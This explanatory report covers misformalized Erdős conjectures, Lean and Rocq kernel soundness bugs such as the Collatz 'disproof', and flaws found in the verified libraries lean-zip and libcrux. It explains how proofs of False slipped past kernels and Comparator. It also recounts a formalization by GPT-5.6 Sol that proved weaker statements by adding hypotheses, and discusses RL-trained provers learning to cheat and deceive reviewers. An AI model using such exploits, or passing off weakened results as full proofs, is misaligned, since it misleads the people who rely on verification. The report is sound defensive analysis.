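4. The maintainers correct the faulty statements, which then face the next round of attempts. If the fault was in the informal source, they report it there, and Bloom has often reworded problems on his website as a result.

The maintainers have fixed 291 misformalizations, which the paper sorts into three levels and six types. Human readers found some of them, and the paper does not report how many were found by provers.

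| Level | What went wrong | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Lean parsed the formula differently, for example because of a misplaced bracket | 9 |
| Translation | the formalizer overlooked how Lean represents an object or operation | 103 |
| Translation | the formalizer left out or changed part of the text | 140 |
| Underspecified | the text relied on an unwritten convention | 23 |
| Source | the statement changed as authors repeated it | 15 |
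| Source | the source contained a mathematical mistake | 1 |

At the translation level, the informal statement is accurate and explicit, and only the Lean version is wrong. For example, a Lean definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. But Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power, and those above the degree are zero, which is even. No polynomial could meet the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials was vacuously true. The corrected definition covers only powers up to the degree.

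An underspecified statement is accurate but leaves out something that specialists take for granted. Problem 58 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green concerns two sets A and B of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether some sum of a member of A and a member of B must be composite, meaning it has a factor other than 1 and itself. The first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards, but it fails for N = 1, where A and B can both be {1} and the only sum is 2, a prime. Green meant the question for sufficiently large N, and the Lean version now includes that condition.

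At the source level, the informal text itself does not state what its author intended. Erdős Problem 918 is about infinite graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give points joined by an edge different colours. The problem is to find a very large graph in which every part with ℵ₁ points has chromatic number ℵ₀, where ℵ₀ is the smallest infinite size and ℵ₁ the next. One of Erdős's papers has the wording "at most ℵ₀", but a later one drops "at most", and an internal draft of the Lean statement followed the later wording.

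AlphaProof found that the draft had a trivial solution, because no such graph exists. If ℵ₁ points are coloured with ℵ₀ colours, some colour must cover ℵ₁ of them, because ℵ₀ colours could not otherwise cover them all. Points of the same colour are not connected, so these ℵ₁ points need only one colour by themselves, which contradicts the requirement that they need ℵ₀. Restoring "at most" to the requirement removes the contradiction.

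A Lean expert can usually repair a translation error by comparing the code with the text. Repairing errors at the other two levels also requires knowing what mathematicians in the field mean, or what an older paper said.

### Restating Erdős Problem 978

Formalizing a problem can also force people to rewrite its informal statement. Problem 978 concerns a polynomial f with whole-number coefficients and degree k that does not factor into simpler polynomials. A number is m-power-free if no prime raised to the power m divides it. The original question was whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n.

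Several attempts to formalize the question showed that it needed more conditions. The restated problem in *Formal Conjectures* requires k to be greater than 3 and not a power of two. It also requires that, for every prime p, there is some n for which p^(k−2) does not divide f(n).

A small example shows why the condition on primes is necessary. Let

f(x) = x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) + 16x + 40.

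This polynomial has degree 5, and Eisenstein's criterion with the prime 5 shows that it does not factor. A product of five consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 8, and so are 16x and 40. So 8 = 2³ divides every value of f, and no value is 3-power-free. The answer to the original question is no for this polynomial, but only because all its values share the factor 8.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978*, a documentation page for the repository, shows a Lean version that rules out a shared factor of p^(k−1) instead of p^(k−2). With k = 5, it excludes only polynomials whose values are all divisible by the fourth power of some prime. The polynomial above is not excluded, since f(0) = 40 and no fourth power of a prime divides 40. It meets every hypothesis of the Lean version and refutes it, but the paper's wording excludes it. The slip may have come from a neighbouring theorem on the same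 page about (k − 1)-power-free values, which uses the exponent k − 1 correctly.

### Questions with more than one reading

As literally stated, Problem 728 was to find numbers a, b and n such that a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, with a and b both larger than εn and a + b larger than n + C log n. (Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.) Setting a = b = n solves this for any ε below 1 when n is large enough. Both products are then n! n!, and a + b is 2n, which is larger than n + C log n for large n.

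Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* notes that Bloom's website showed this trivial version. The corrected Lean statement takes ε to be small and adds an upper limit on a + b, which must now exceed n by between C log n and C′ log n.

In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) recounts that on 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced the first AI solution, a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem was vaguely worded at the time, and the proof settled one reading of it. Participants on the website's forum were not sure that Erdős had meant that reading, and they agreed to treat the proof as a partial result.

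The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version that the forum had by then identified as the real problem. The model answered that it could, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January. The proof shows that, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, there are infinitely many examples in which a + b − n lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. According to Google DeepMind's page, the result "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended", though Erdős died in 1996 and cannot confirm this.

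Other AI results have also depended on how a problem is interpreted. AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that combines AlphaProof with a language model, attempted the 353 Erdős statements then in the repository and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved only four.

Problem 741 was one of the unclear cases because it refers to the "density" of a set without defining the term. Density is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to the set. For some sets, this share does not approach a single value as one counts higher, so mathematicians distinguish an upper density from a lower one. The agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density is still open.

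### How FrontierMath Erdős guards its statements

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, consists of 68 conjectures formalized in Lean, all open in August 2026. A model scores only by proving or disproving them. A misformalized conjecture could give a model credit for an important discovery it had not made, so the benchmark depends heavily on its conjectures being formalized correctly.

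Its main safeguard is Bloom, who knows the problems and their history. He chose the 68 conjectures. Where a problem contained several possible questions, he picked the one that best captured its spirit. This was usually the hardest one, which also makes a trivial reading less likely. Fifty of the statements came from Formal Conjectures, so they had been through its reviews and prover runs. Epoch AI generated the other 18 with an automatic formalization system, and Bloom checked each against the original problem.

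A program called Comparator then accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the statement that Epoch AI supplied. This stops a model from substituting an easier theorem, but it doesn't catch errors in the supplied statement.

The results suggest that the statements have few easy loopholes. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, at costs of $218 and $247, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more. It also completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures without resolving any. If a forgotten condition had made one of these conjectures trivial, Astra would probably have found the shortcut. The failures are much weaker evidence against faults that leave a conjecture hard.

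### A formal proof with extra assumptions

When the same AI system writes both the formal statement and the proof, it can also make the task easier by adding assumptions. *An Equidistribution Conjecture for Quotient-Closed and Submodule-Closed Subcategories* (Enomoto, 2026) describes such a case in unusual detail. The paper conjectures that two ways of selecting building blocks from certain algebraic structures always produce equally many selections of each size, and it proves this for several classes of structure. AI models contributed to most of the proofs. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also reviewed the manuscript repeatedly.

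On 31 July 2026 Enomoto asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalize the paper in Lean, which took the model eight days. On the second day, the work exposed gaps in the arguments for selections of sizes three and four that several independent AI reviews had missed. A reviewer can accept a plausible-looking step, but Lean's kernel requires every step. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired the arguments and their formal versions.

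Lean accepted the finished development, but the development didn't prove the theorem in the paper. A comparison with the manuscript on 9 August showed that two branches of the main theorem depended on auxiliary hypotheses that nobody had derived from the paper's assumptions. The paper's theorem was that its assumptions A imply the conclusion C, while the Lean version proved only that A and the extra hypotheses H together imply C. Further work removed the extra hypotheses, and by 10 August the formalization covered the results used in the paper.

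The formalization exposed gaps in the informal proofs that reviewers had missed, but it did not reveal that its own statements differed from those in the paper. Only reading the two side by side showed that.

### Wrong statements that give no warning

A prover exposes a misformalization only if it proves or refutes the faulty statement. A false statement may have a short counterexample, and a statement that is too weak may have a short proof. But if the faulty statement is a different conjecture that is as hard as the intended one, the prover fails on it just as it would have failed on the intended one, so the failure doesn't reveal the error.

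The maintainers of Formal Conjectures measured how often this happens on a fixed set of 100 statements, using repository corrections together with checks by people and language models. They found 14 unfaithful statements and regard that as a minimum:

- Seven were valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones.
- Four were unprovable as stated.
- Three were weaker than intended, and at most two of these had a trivial shortcut.

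So half of the known faults were of a kind that a prover can't easily exploit. The four unprovable statements should have been easier to catch, since a false statement has a disproof, yet AlphaProof produced no disproofs on this set in any of its evaluation runs. The sample probably understates provers' ability, because earlier AI runs had already removed some of the easy cases. It consists of solved research problems, textbook problems and supporting statements, but no open conjectures, for which the rate could be quite different.

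As provers improve, they will solve more of the faulty statements, but a proof will become weaker evidence that its statement is faulty. Suppose that 10 of every 100 statements are faulty and that a prover solves half of the faulty ones. If it solves only 1% of the faithful ones, about 85% of its proofs are of faulty statements. If it solves 25%, the share falls to about 18%.

These figures are only an illustration, but real solutions are no longer rare. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions from anyone. A proof that takes a few minutes is still more suspicious than one that takes fifteen hours. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures inspect every result on an open conjecture by hand, however long the proof took to find.

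They also give provers easier statements to attack. More than a third of the repository consists of tests and basic facts about its definitions, and many open conjectures appear beside solved special cases. For example, the Hadamard conjecture is that Hadamard matrices, square grids of 1s and −1s with a certain regularity, exist in every size 4k. It is known to hold for every k up to 166. If the definition of such a matrix were wrong, a prover might be able to refute one of these small cases even though the full conjecture is far out of its reach. Special cases can expose errors in the definitions they share with the main conjecture. But if the formalizer left a condition out of only the main conjecture, the special cases can all be correct and not reveal the error.

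## Proof checkers: proofs of falsehood in Rocq and Lean

Careful readers such as Bloom can make sure that a formal conjecture means what Erdős meant, but a prover can still get credit for a false result if a bug makes the proof checker accept an invalid proof. In 2026, people working with AI models found such bugs in Lean and in the separate programs that double-check its verdicts.

### What a kernel does

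People who write Lean proofs rarely spell out every step. They call tactics, small programs that search for the missing steps, and a part of Lean called the elaborator assembles the results into one complete expression, which the kernel checks. In Lean's logic, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. The kernel therefore checks a proof much as a compiler checks that a function declared to return a number does so. Even tactics full of bugs can't make Lean accept a false statement, as long as the kernel rejects the bad expressions they produce. Rocq works in much the same way.

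The type False should contain no expressions. If a bug allows one, every statement becomes provable. For example, a sorting program that always returns the empty list violates a contract that correctly requires an ordered rearrangement of the input, but anyone with a proof of False could prove in one more line that the program meets the contract. A similar line would prove that it doesn't. The kernel's approval would then be no evidence of whether any program satisfies its specification.

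Finding such a bug doesn't make older proofs wrong. Most of the bugs found in 2026 need an odd construction that nobody would write by accident, so the danger comes from provers that look for one. Lean's guidance on validating proofs separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. Proofs from an AI that has learned to get them accepted by any means belong in the malicious category, even if nobody told it to cheat.

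Ordinary testing is a poor way to find these bugs. *Lean4Lean* (2024), the paper that introduced a second kernel for Lean, explains that they are rare and tend to occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong, so nobody wrote a test. Other proof assistants have them too. One count of Agda's issue tracker found 74 closed and 9 open issues under the label for proofs of False.

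### Comparator and the second kernels

Lean lets a proof file run its own code while Lean processes it. Mathematicians use this to define notation and tactics, but a malicious file can use it to tamper with Lean before the kernel has checked anything. Comparator, the program that Epoch AI used to guard its conjectures, deals with this in several steps:

1. It processes the submitted file in a sandbox, which limits what the file's code can reach.
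2. It exports the finished statements and proofs as plain data that can't run code.
3. It compares the exported statement with a trusted copy of the one that the prover was supposed to prove.
4. It has Lean's kernel check the exported proof.

Lean's official kernel is written in C++. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* describes an optional check by a second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust as an independent implementation of Lean's logic. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is another kernel, written in Lean itself.

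A second kernel helps because an invalid proof passes only if both kernels accept it. Accidental mistakes will seldom produce such a proof, but an attacker can search for one.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep applying one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even and otherwise multiply it by three and add one. Starting from 6, the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture has been open for nearly a century.

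On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that appeared to refute it. The proof had no missing steps, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported the bug as issue 14576. The Lean team had a fix an hour later and released it the same day.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a discussion-site post by skybrian, quotes at length from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. The bug was in how the kernel handled nested types. Lean users define most types by listing the ways to build their values. For example, a tree can be built from a label and a list of smaller trees. This type is nested because its definition mentions trees inside another type, the list. The kernel handles such a definition by generating an auxiliary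 type.

A type can have a parameter that none of its values uses. Such a parameter didn't appear in the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An attacker could supply an ill-formed expression there and get a proof of False accepted.

Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the same position and rejects the bad expression. An attacker had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura describes the bug as a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

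Comparator did not help, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026). It exports the proof faithfully but relies on the kernel to check it, and the kernel was at fault. nanoda did check the position that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression read a field from a record, nanoda did not verify the name of the record's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before the Lean bug was reported. The Collatz proof exploited both bugs by filling the position that Lean's kernel skipped with an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

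It is unclear why the two bugs surfaced so close together. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available. Both could be partly right. If the model had seen the report, it built a published bug in one kernel into an exploit of another. That is less impressive than finding two bugs, but it is enough for an attacker whose victims update their software late.

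De Moura concluded that a second kernel is still worth having, because the attack needed two distinct bugs, but that users have to keep both kernels up to date.

### Why a port shared the bug

lean4lean accepted the bad definition as well, but it needed no second bug. Its code for defining types is a port of the official kernel's, so it had copied the missing check. The page Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean comes directly from the C++ kernel, probably shares some of its bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". A different programming language protects against some errors, such as a memory fault in C++, but someone who translates an algorithm faithfully also translates its omissions.

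*Lean4Lean* had already given reasons for and against writing the second kernel in Lean. It acknowledged that it would be better to write a truly independent checker in another language, and pointed to nanoda and a Scala project.

Three further bugs, which Lean fixed in September, complicate the simple rule suggested by the July case, which was to trust the independent kernel and discount the port. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found all three with the company's internal models and reported them, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0 (2026).

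In one of them, the kernel allowed data to be read out of a proof. This is unsafe because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so someone could build one proof containing 0 and another containing 1, and conclude that 0 equals 1. To prevent this, the kernel has to recognise which expressions are proofs. When it couldn't tell, it should have rejected the expression, but it treated the expression as a non-proof and skipped the protection. The independent kernel, nanoda, also accepted the resulting proof of False, but the Lean team believes that the port, lean4lean, does not have the bug.

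Another bug was in how the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons. The kernel's equality test sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions, so it can confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, but not that a equals c. To save time, the kernel stored positive results and linked them together, so whether it accepted a = c depended on which comparisons it had already made. An attacker could derive False by choosing the order of the comparisons. An OpenAI agent used the report of this bug to produce two different working exploits, both of which nanoda rejects.

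The remaining bug was in Lean's memory management rather than its logic. Lean uses a 32-bit counter to track how many places in memory refer to each object. A proof could overflow this counter, which corrupted the object. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove False.

| Bug in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| unchecked argument in a nested type | does not have it | has it |
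| proofs mistaken for data | has it | believed not to have it |
| answers that depend on earlier questions | rejects both known exploits | not reported |
| overflowing memory counter | unaffected | runs on the same Lean runtime |

The official kernel and lean4lean would both have accepted a bad proof that exploited the first bug, and the official kernel and nanoda would both have accepted one that exploited the second. Requiring current versions of all three to accept a proof would apparently have caught both. So a port can still be useful, though its agreement with the original is weaker evidence than an independent kernel's. The second bug also suggests that two programmers working separately can make the same mistake, perhaps because that part of the logic is easy to get wrong.

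### Bugs around the kernel

Several other reports from the same months describe bugs that were easier to contain. Patrick Hulin found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) announced the fix on 22 July, three days before the Collatz proof appeared. An attacker could exploit the bug only from code running in the same process as the kernel. Such code already has cruder ways of getting a bad proof accepted, and Comparator isolates that code from the kernel that does the final check.

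After the Collatz case, the Lean team looked for more bugs. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (2026), from 10 August, list twelve changes, including fixes for Hulin's bug and Kumar's. The team classifies five of the twelve as fixes for definite soundness bugs, which could let Lean accept a false statement. Two of the five bugs affected people who used Comparator with only the official kernel. Most of the other changes add checks for conditions that the kernel had relied on without verifying.

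*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bug outside Lean's kernel that Trail of Bits came across while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. The bug was in a function that cuts a piece out of a string. According to the function's logical definition, a request for a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position returns an empty string. The compiled version, which runs when speed matters, returned the whole original string. Lean could therefore prove that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty, and Trail of Bits used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

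The trick depends on native_decide, which lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code, so users have to trust the compiler too. Lean records this as an extra axiom, and a reader can spot this kind of attack with one command that lists the theorem's assumptions. That command wouldn't reveal a kernel bug. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the underlying memory fault about 90 minutes after the report. The mismatch between the definition and the compiled code took five days to fix.

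Lean also depends on GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Lean 4.34.0 requires a recent version of GMP because bugs in older ones could, in rare cases, make Lean accept false results. Kernels that call the same faulty library can share its errors, even if their code is otherwise independent.

### More kernels, or a smaller one

De Moura's answer is to have many independent kernels. Slides for a June 2026 talk, published by Lean (2026), explain that when two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug that neither would have revealed alone. Each kernel a user adds also makes an attack harder if the attacker needs a separate bug for each one. After the Collatz case, the organisation that develops Lean promised to invest in more implementations and more testing.

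Anyone can submit a kernel to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs each one on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. In February 2026 it had five kernels, of which Breitner (2026) considered three serious and complete. By 28 November it listed 36, including some written in COBOL and Fortran, though some were variants of one another. The fastest checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about a minute of computing time, while the official kernel takes about 34 minutes. Running a fast extra kernel alongside the official one therefore adds little computing time.

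The arena's results also show the limits of counting kernels. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean now reject all 97 invalid proofs in the collection, but the collection can contain only mistakes that somebody has thought of. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* explains that the arena also records a nanoda crash as a rejection. Six entries, written in five programming languages, wrongly accept the same invalid proof, which involves a nested type, though two of the six are versions of one program.

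Disagreement between kernels can also be a false alarm. lean4lean rejects seven of the valid proofs, including a large development about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. Anyone who requires all kernels to agree will sometimes have to find out why a correct proof failed, and a user who often has to do this may stop using lean4lean.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* is Lawrence Paulson's response to the Collatz case. Paulson, who co-created the proof assistant Isabelle, grants that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, but he questions whether Lean's kernel should do so much. HOL Light, another proof assistant, has a kernel of about 500 lines. Code outside the kernel builds complicated types and recursive functions from simpler ideas, so a mistake in that code produces an error instead of a false theorem. Lean and Rocq handle both in the kernel, partly because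 their users want to run programs inside proofs.

The bugs of 2026 support Paulson's complaint to some extent. Nested types caused the July bug, and the attack on the stored comparisons also used the machinery for defining types. But moving that machinery out of Lean's kernel would be a very large change, and Breitner has tried an approach that takes less work. His lean-inductive-models translates type definitions into simpler ones and checks the translation. It caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits and rejects all 97 invalid proofs in the arena.

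A proof that the kernel itself is correct would go further. Kumar co-wrote Candle, a checker for the logic of HOL Light that comes with such a proof, and Carneiro and others are working towards one for lean4lean. Nested types are among the last parts of Lean's logic they have to formalize.

### A bet on 48 hours of scrutiny

Even if a bad proof gets past every kernel, an expert might still notice it. In September 2026 two people who work with formal methods bet $256 on whether experts will notice such a proof in time, with the winnings going to charity. One has a background in cybersecurity and formal methods but is not a Lean expert. The other writes and reviews programs that manipulate Lean code for a living.

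The first bettor wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it on Lean's public forum, and nobody discovers the flaw for at least 48 hours after it gets this attention. The proof counts as flawed if it exploits a bug or proves a subtly wrong statement.

The Collatz proof would not have been accepted as valid. Three days passed before Gopinathan reported the kernel bug, but both Claude and the people who reviewed the proof could tell that it was a cheat.

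The security specialist expects to win because of how companies train models. Theorem proving suits reinforcement learning because a computer can score every attempt, but models trained this way regularly learn to cheat. A model rewarded for getting proofs past Lean's kernel, and past whatever monitors its developer uses, has practised deceiving reviewers. The specialist suspects that some of the bugs OpenAI reported may have been found when a model cheated in training. Lean's release notes, however, attribute them to adversarial testing, which suggests a deliberate search.

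He also argues from experience in security, where attackers keep finding attacks that nobody had modelled. Rowhammer, for example, changes data in memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells, which breaks programmers' assumptions about the hardware. A proof could conceivably do something similar with an innocent-looking tactic.

The Lean programmer agrees with much of this. He expects more kernel bugs, expects AI models to find them, and doesn't trust the models not to cheat. He bets the other way because he thinks exploits are brittle. The kernel accepted the definition in the Collatz proof, but anyone who printed it as source code and ran that through Lean would have seen an error immediately. Lean users can inspect an object in many such ways, and an exploit has to look normal in all of them.

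He adds that code that attacks Lean has to call distinctive functions, which reviewers can often find with a text search. If they suspect the kernel, they can load the exported data into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it without running any of the attacker's code.

He worries most about the size of proofs. He believes experts can audit a small proof well, but a model can write millions of lines and hide an exploit anywhere in them. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Trail of Bits mentions, has 13 million lines. Automated inspection helps if someone has thought of the right check. He also admits that he gave little thought to flaws in the trusted statement, which would leave no trace in the kernel or the code.

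His case is persuasive for a proof that everyone has reason to doubt. A refutation of Collatz raises suspicion, and experts had a good idea of what to look for. A flawed proof of something mathematicians already believe would raise less suspicion, and a flawed proof of a routine lemma inside a verified program might never reach the forum. Even if the flaw goes unnoticed for years, the first bettor can't win the bet on such a proof unless two experts take an interest in it.

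## Verified software: an AI attack on lean-zip and an audit of libcrux

An attacker can find flaws in verified software even if the proof checker has no bugs. In 2026 a Claude agent attacked lean-zip, a compression library with proofs in Lean, and the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi audited libcrux, a cryptographic library with proofs in F\*. The agent ran the program millions of times and found faults in code that the proofs did not cover. Kobeissi read the source code and found similar faults, and also errors in the specifications.

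### What the lean-zip proofs cover

lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. Ten AI agents wrote the program and its proofs autonomously, according to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026. One of the main theorems covers any sequence of bytes shorter than a gigabyte, at any compression level. If lean-zip compresses the data and then decompresses the result, it returns exactly the original data.

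On its own, this specification is weak, because a program that copied its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it. lean-zip also has proofs about the compressed format and the checksums, which make it harder for such a program to meet the full specification. The theorem also doesn't cover how the decompressor handles data that lean-zip did not compress, such as a damaged or malicious file, which is the kind of data an attacker would send.

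### 105 million runs

The blogger removed all theorems, specifications and documentation, because an agent that knew the code was verified might give up early. The blogger then gave the agent a weekend and a set of tools for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and watching for crashes. Some of the tools also detect memory errors that don't crash the program, such as reading past the end of an array.

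The agent started 16 fuzzers on six parts of the library, including the code that extracts ZIP archives. It also wrote 48 test files modelled on known attacks on zlib. In about 19 hours, the fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

One bug was in the Lean runtime, the code that compiled Lean programs use for basic tasks such as reserving memory. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It stores the sum as a 64-bit number, which can't exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n equals that maximum, the sum should be 2⁶⁴ + 23, but it wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but reads data into them as if there were room for n, so it overwrites adjacent memory.

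A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger the bug if its header gives the largest possible size for its contents. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a five-line program unrelated to compression can also trigger it.

The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. The parser tries to allocate as much memory as the header declares for the contents, without comparing that size with the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a declared size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore makes the program run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use such a file to shut down a service that accepts uploads. The standard unzip program checks the declared size first.

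Both findings were at the verification boundary, not in the specification or the proof checker. In the formal model, allocating an array of n bytes always yields n bytes, but the running program got 23 bytes. Lean's kernel depends on the same runtime, so a memory bug there could in principle be used to attack the proof checker, as the overflowing counter was later in the year. The blogger did not try to turn this bug into a proof of False.

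The archive parser had no theorems even before the blogger stripped the code, and the blogger attributes the crash to a missing specification (kirancodes.me). But an ordinary specification might not have prevented it. Lean's logic has no memory limit, so a theorem about which bytes the parser returns could be true of a program that crashes in practice. Whoever wrote the specification would have had to think of a more specific requirement, such as that the parser never requests more memory than the file could fill.

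The absence of memory errors in the verified code is weaker evidence for the value of the proofs than it first appears. Lean's design rules out most memory errors even in programs without theorems, and the unverified archive parser had no memory error of its own. The tools also mainly checked for crashes and memory errors, while the theorem is about whether the output is correct. A 2011 experiment is more informative about correct output. Yang and colleagues tested compilers with randomly generated programs and found bugs in the unverified front end of CompCert, a verified C compiler, but none in its verified optimisation passes.

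### Thirteen flaws in libcrux

libcrux is a library written in the language Rust by Cryspen, a company that Kobeissi's writings mostly call CE Labs. It includes ML-KEM, a method by which two parties can agree on a secret key that even a quantum computer should not be able to work out. The US government standard FIPS 203 defines ML-KEM. Cryspen uses a tool called hax to translate the Rust code into F\*, where its engineers prove that the translation meets a formal version of the standard.

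*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. One of these mixed up the order of bytes on some processors and caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was in a 32-bit counter that hpke-rs used to number encrypted messages. The encryption is secure only if no number repeats, but after about 4.3 billion messages the counter silently returned to zero. With one common cipher, an attacker could then forge messages.

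The other four were in the specifications and proofs. Three concern ML-KEM. The fourth is a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, a digital signature scheme, and undermines the proofs that rely on it.

Kobeissi's posts about the audit mention no AI tools. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, published by his consultancy, Symbolic Software, attributes the ML-KEM findings to "one fork and a careful read". The libcrux audit therefore shows what a human expert can find, unlike the lean-zip run, which used an AI agent.

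Kobeissi has a conflict of interest in judging Cryspen, because his consultancy sells audits and released a competitor to hpke-rs in May 2026. But readers can check the main specification error themselves with a few lines of arithmetic.

### A wrong constant in the specification

ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To save space, it compresses some of them to d bits and later decompresses them to roughly the original value. With q = 3,329, the standard defines the decompression of a number y as

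q × y / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number.

The error came from how programs round:

1. Whole-number division discards the remainder, so it always rounds down. To round to the nearest whole number instead, a program adds half the divisor before dividing.
2. Compression divides by q, so it has to add half of 3,329, which is 1,664 after rounding down.
3. Decompression divides by 2ᵈ, so it has to add half of that, which is 2ᵈ⁻¹.
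4. The specification added 1,664 in both places.

For d = 4 and y = 1, the correct calculation is (3,329 + 8) / 16, which gives 208, but the specification uses (3,329 + 1,664) / 16, which gives 312. Zero should decompress to zero, but under the specification it decompresses to 104.

Symbolic Software's post slightly overstates the error by claiming that the two formulas disagree on every input for d = 1, 4, 5, 10 and 11. This is true for the first four values, but for d = 11 the constants are 1,664 and 1,024, both smaller than the divisor of 2,048, so zero correctly decompresses to zero with both formulas. They disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

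Where the formulas disagree, the specification is both weak and too strict, because it accepts only a wrong answer and rejects the right one. The Rust code used the correct formula, so a failed proof should have exposed the error. But the build settings made F\* admit the relevant module, accepting its proofs without checking them. The error had been in the file since its first version, in August 2024.

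Since the running code was right, this error did not endanger anyone's messages, and fuzzing the Rust code would not have revealed it. To find such an error, an attacker has to compare the specification with the standard or run the specification on a case with a known answer. The agent that attacked lean-zip couldn't have found one, because the blogger had removed the specifications.

### Two more errors in ML-KEM

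The second error in the ML-KEM specification concerns a transform that speeds up polynomial multiplication. The transform turns a polynomial's 256 coefficients into another 256 numbers, and a program must reverse it before adding the result to an ordinary polynomial. The specification left out the reversal in one step of encryption, although it included it in a nearly identical step two lines earlier. Kobeissi compares the mistake to adding a sound's frequencies to its waveform. Once again the Rust code was correct, as was the English comment above it, and the error was only in the formal annotation.

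The remaining ML-KEM error is in a proof. A lemma states that every output of a certain function fits in one bit, but the function produces 12-bit numbers. The developer had apparently copied the lemma from a one-bit version and forgotten to change the bound. F\* would have rejected it, but by default the build skipped proofs that took a long time to check, and Kobeissi found no automated job that turned them back on. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module as fully verified, while a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax".

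The documentation placed the modules containing these errors inside the verification boundary, but under the build settings F\* wasn't checking their proofs, so in practice the code was outside it. Kobeissi's complaint is largely about that difference, and he uses "verification theatre" to describe a gap between claimed and actual verification. He found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but he reports that the two projects differ in how well they document the limits of their proofs and whether they run the proofs automatically.

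### Cryspen's reply

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), a week after Kobeissi published his first findings and before the specification errors became public. He argues that verification is valuable because it removes whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so reviewers and testers can concentrate on the rest. A verified library can still have bugs, and in his experience they appear in unverified parts, such as processor-specific code and the wrappers that connect components.

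His main evidence is HACL\*, an older cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified F\* code, from which they generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Most bugs users reported over nine years were in about 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. The developers also twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs.

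Bhargavan describes libcrux as a young library, still in pre-release, whose guarantees cover only the verified modules. Users also have to trust F\*, hax, the Rust compiler and the system libraries. He acknowledges two recent bugs, one of which he introduced, and writes that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He invites people to report any, and asks reviewers to work constructively with the company and give it time to investigate.

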